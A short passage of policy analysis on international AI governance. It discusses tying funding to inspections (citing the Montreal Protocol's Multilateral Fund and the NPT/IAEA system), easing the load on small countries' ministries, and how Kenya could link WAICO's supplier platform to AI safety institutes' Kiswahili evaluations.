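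Separate bodies can still carry out a linked bargain if one makes its help conditional on cooperation with the other. In the example of A and B, a development fund could pay B each year as long as a separate inspectorate confirmed that B had given it access. Without that condition, B would avoid the inspectorate and A would not pay into the fund. The Multilateral Fund has a roughly similar condition. It has its own committee and staff, but its payments are tied to the Montreal Protocol's targets. Work is also divided in the nuclear system, where the NPT sets the main duties, the IAEA inspects, and exporting governments decide what to sell.

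Sharing weather data, language tests and warnings about runaway AI agents can benefit all parties without being linked to other subjects. Making it conditional on progress elsewhere would only let governments use it as leverage in disputes over tariffs or aid. Linkage is worth the trouble for subjects that one side would otherwise refuse, such as inspections or expensive computing infrastructure.

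Having several bodies places a heavier burden on small countries. A ministry with two AI specialists may miss the meeting that decides whether it gets a grant. The bodies could reduce this burden by accepting the same reports and test results, and by meeting in the same place during the same week.

Countries that belong to several bodies could begin linking the bodies' work without a new treaty. Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement and has helped the safety institutes judge AI models' answers in Kiswahili. Once WAICO has the two further ratifications it needs, Kenya could propose that suppliers on WAICO's matching platform publish their results on those tests. WAICO's members would learn more about what suppliers offer them, and the institutes' work would reach ministries that have never had an institute.
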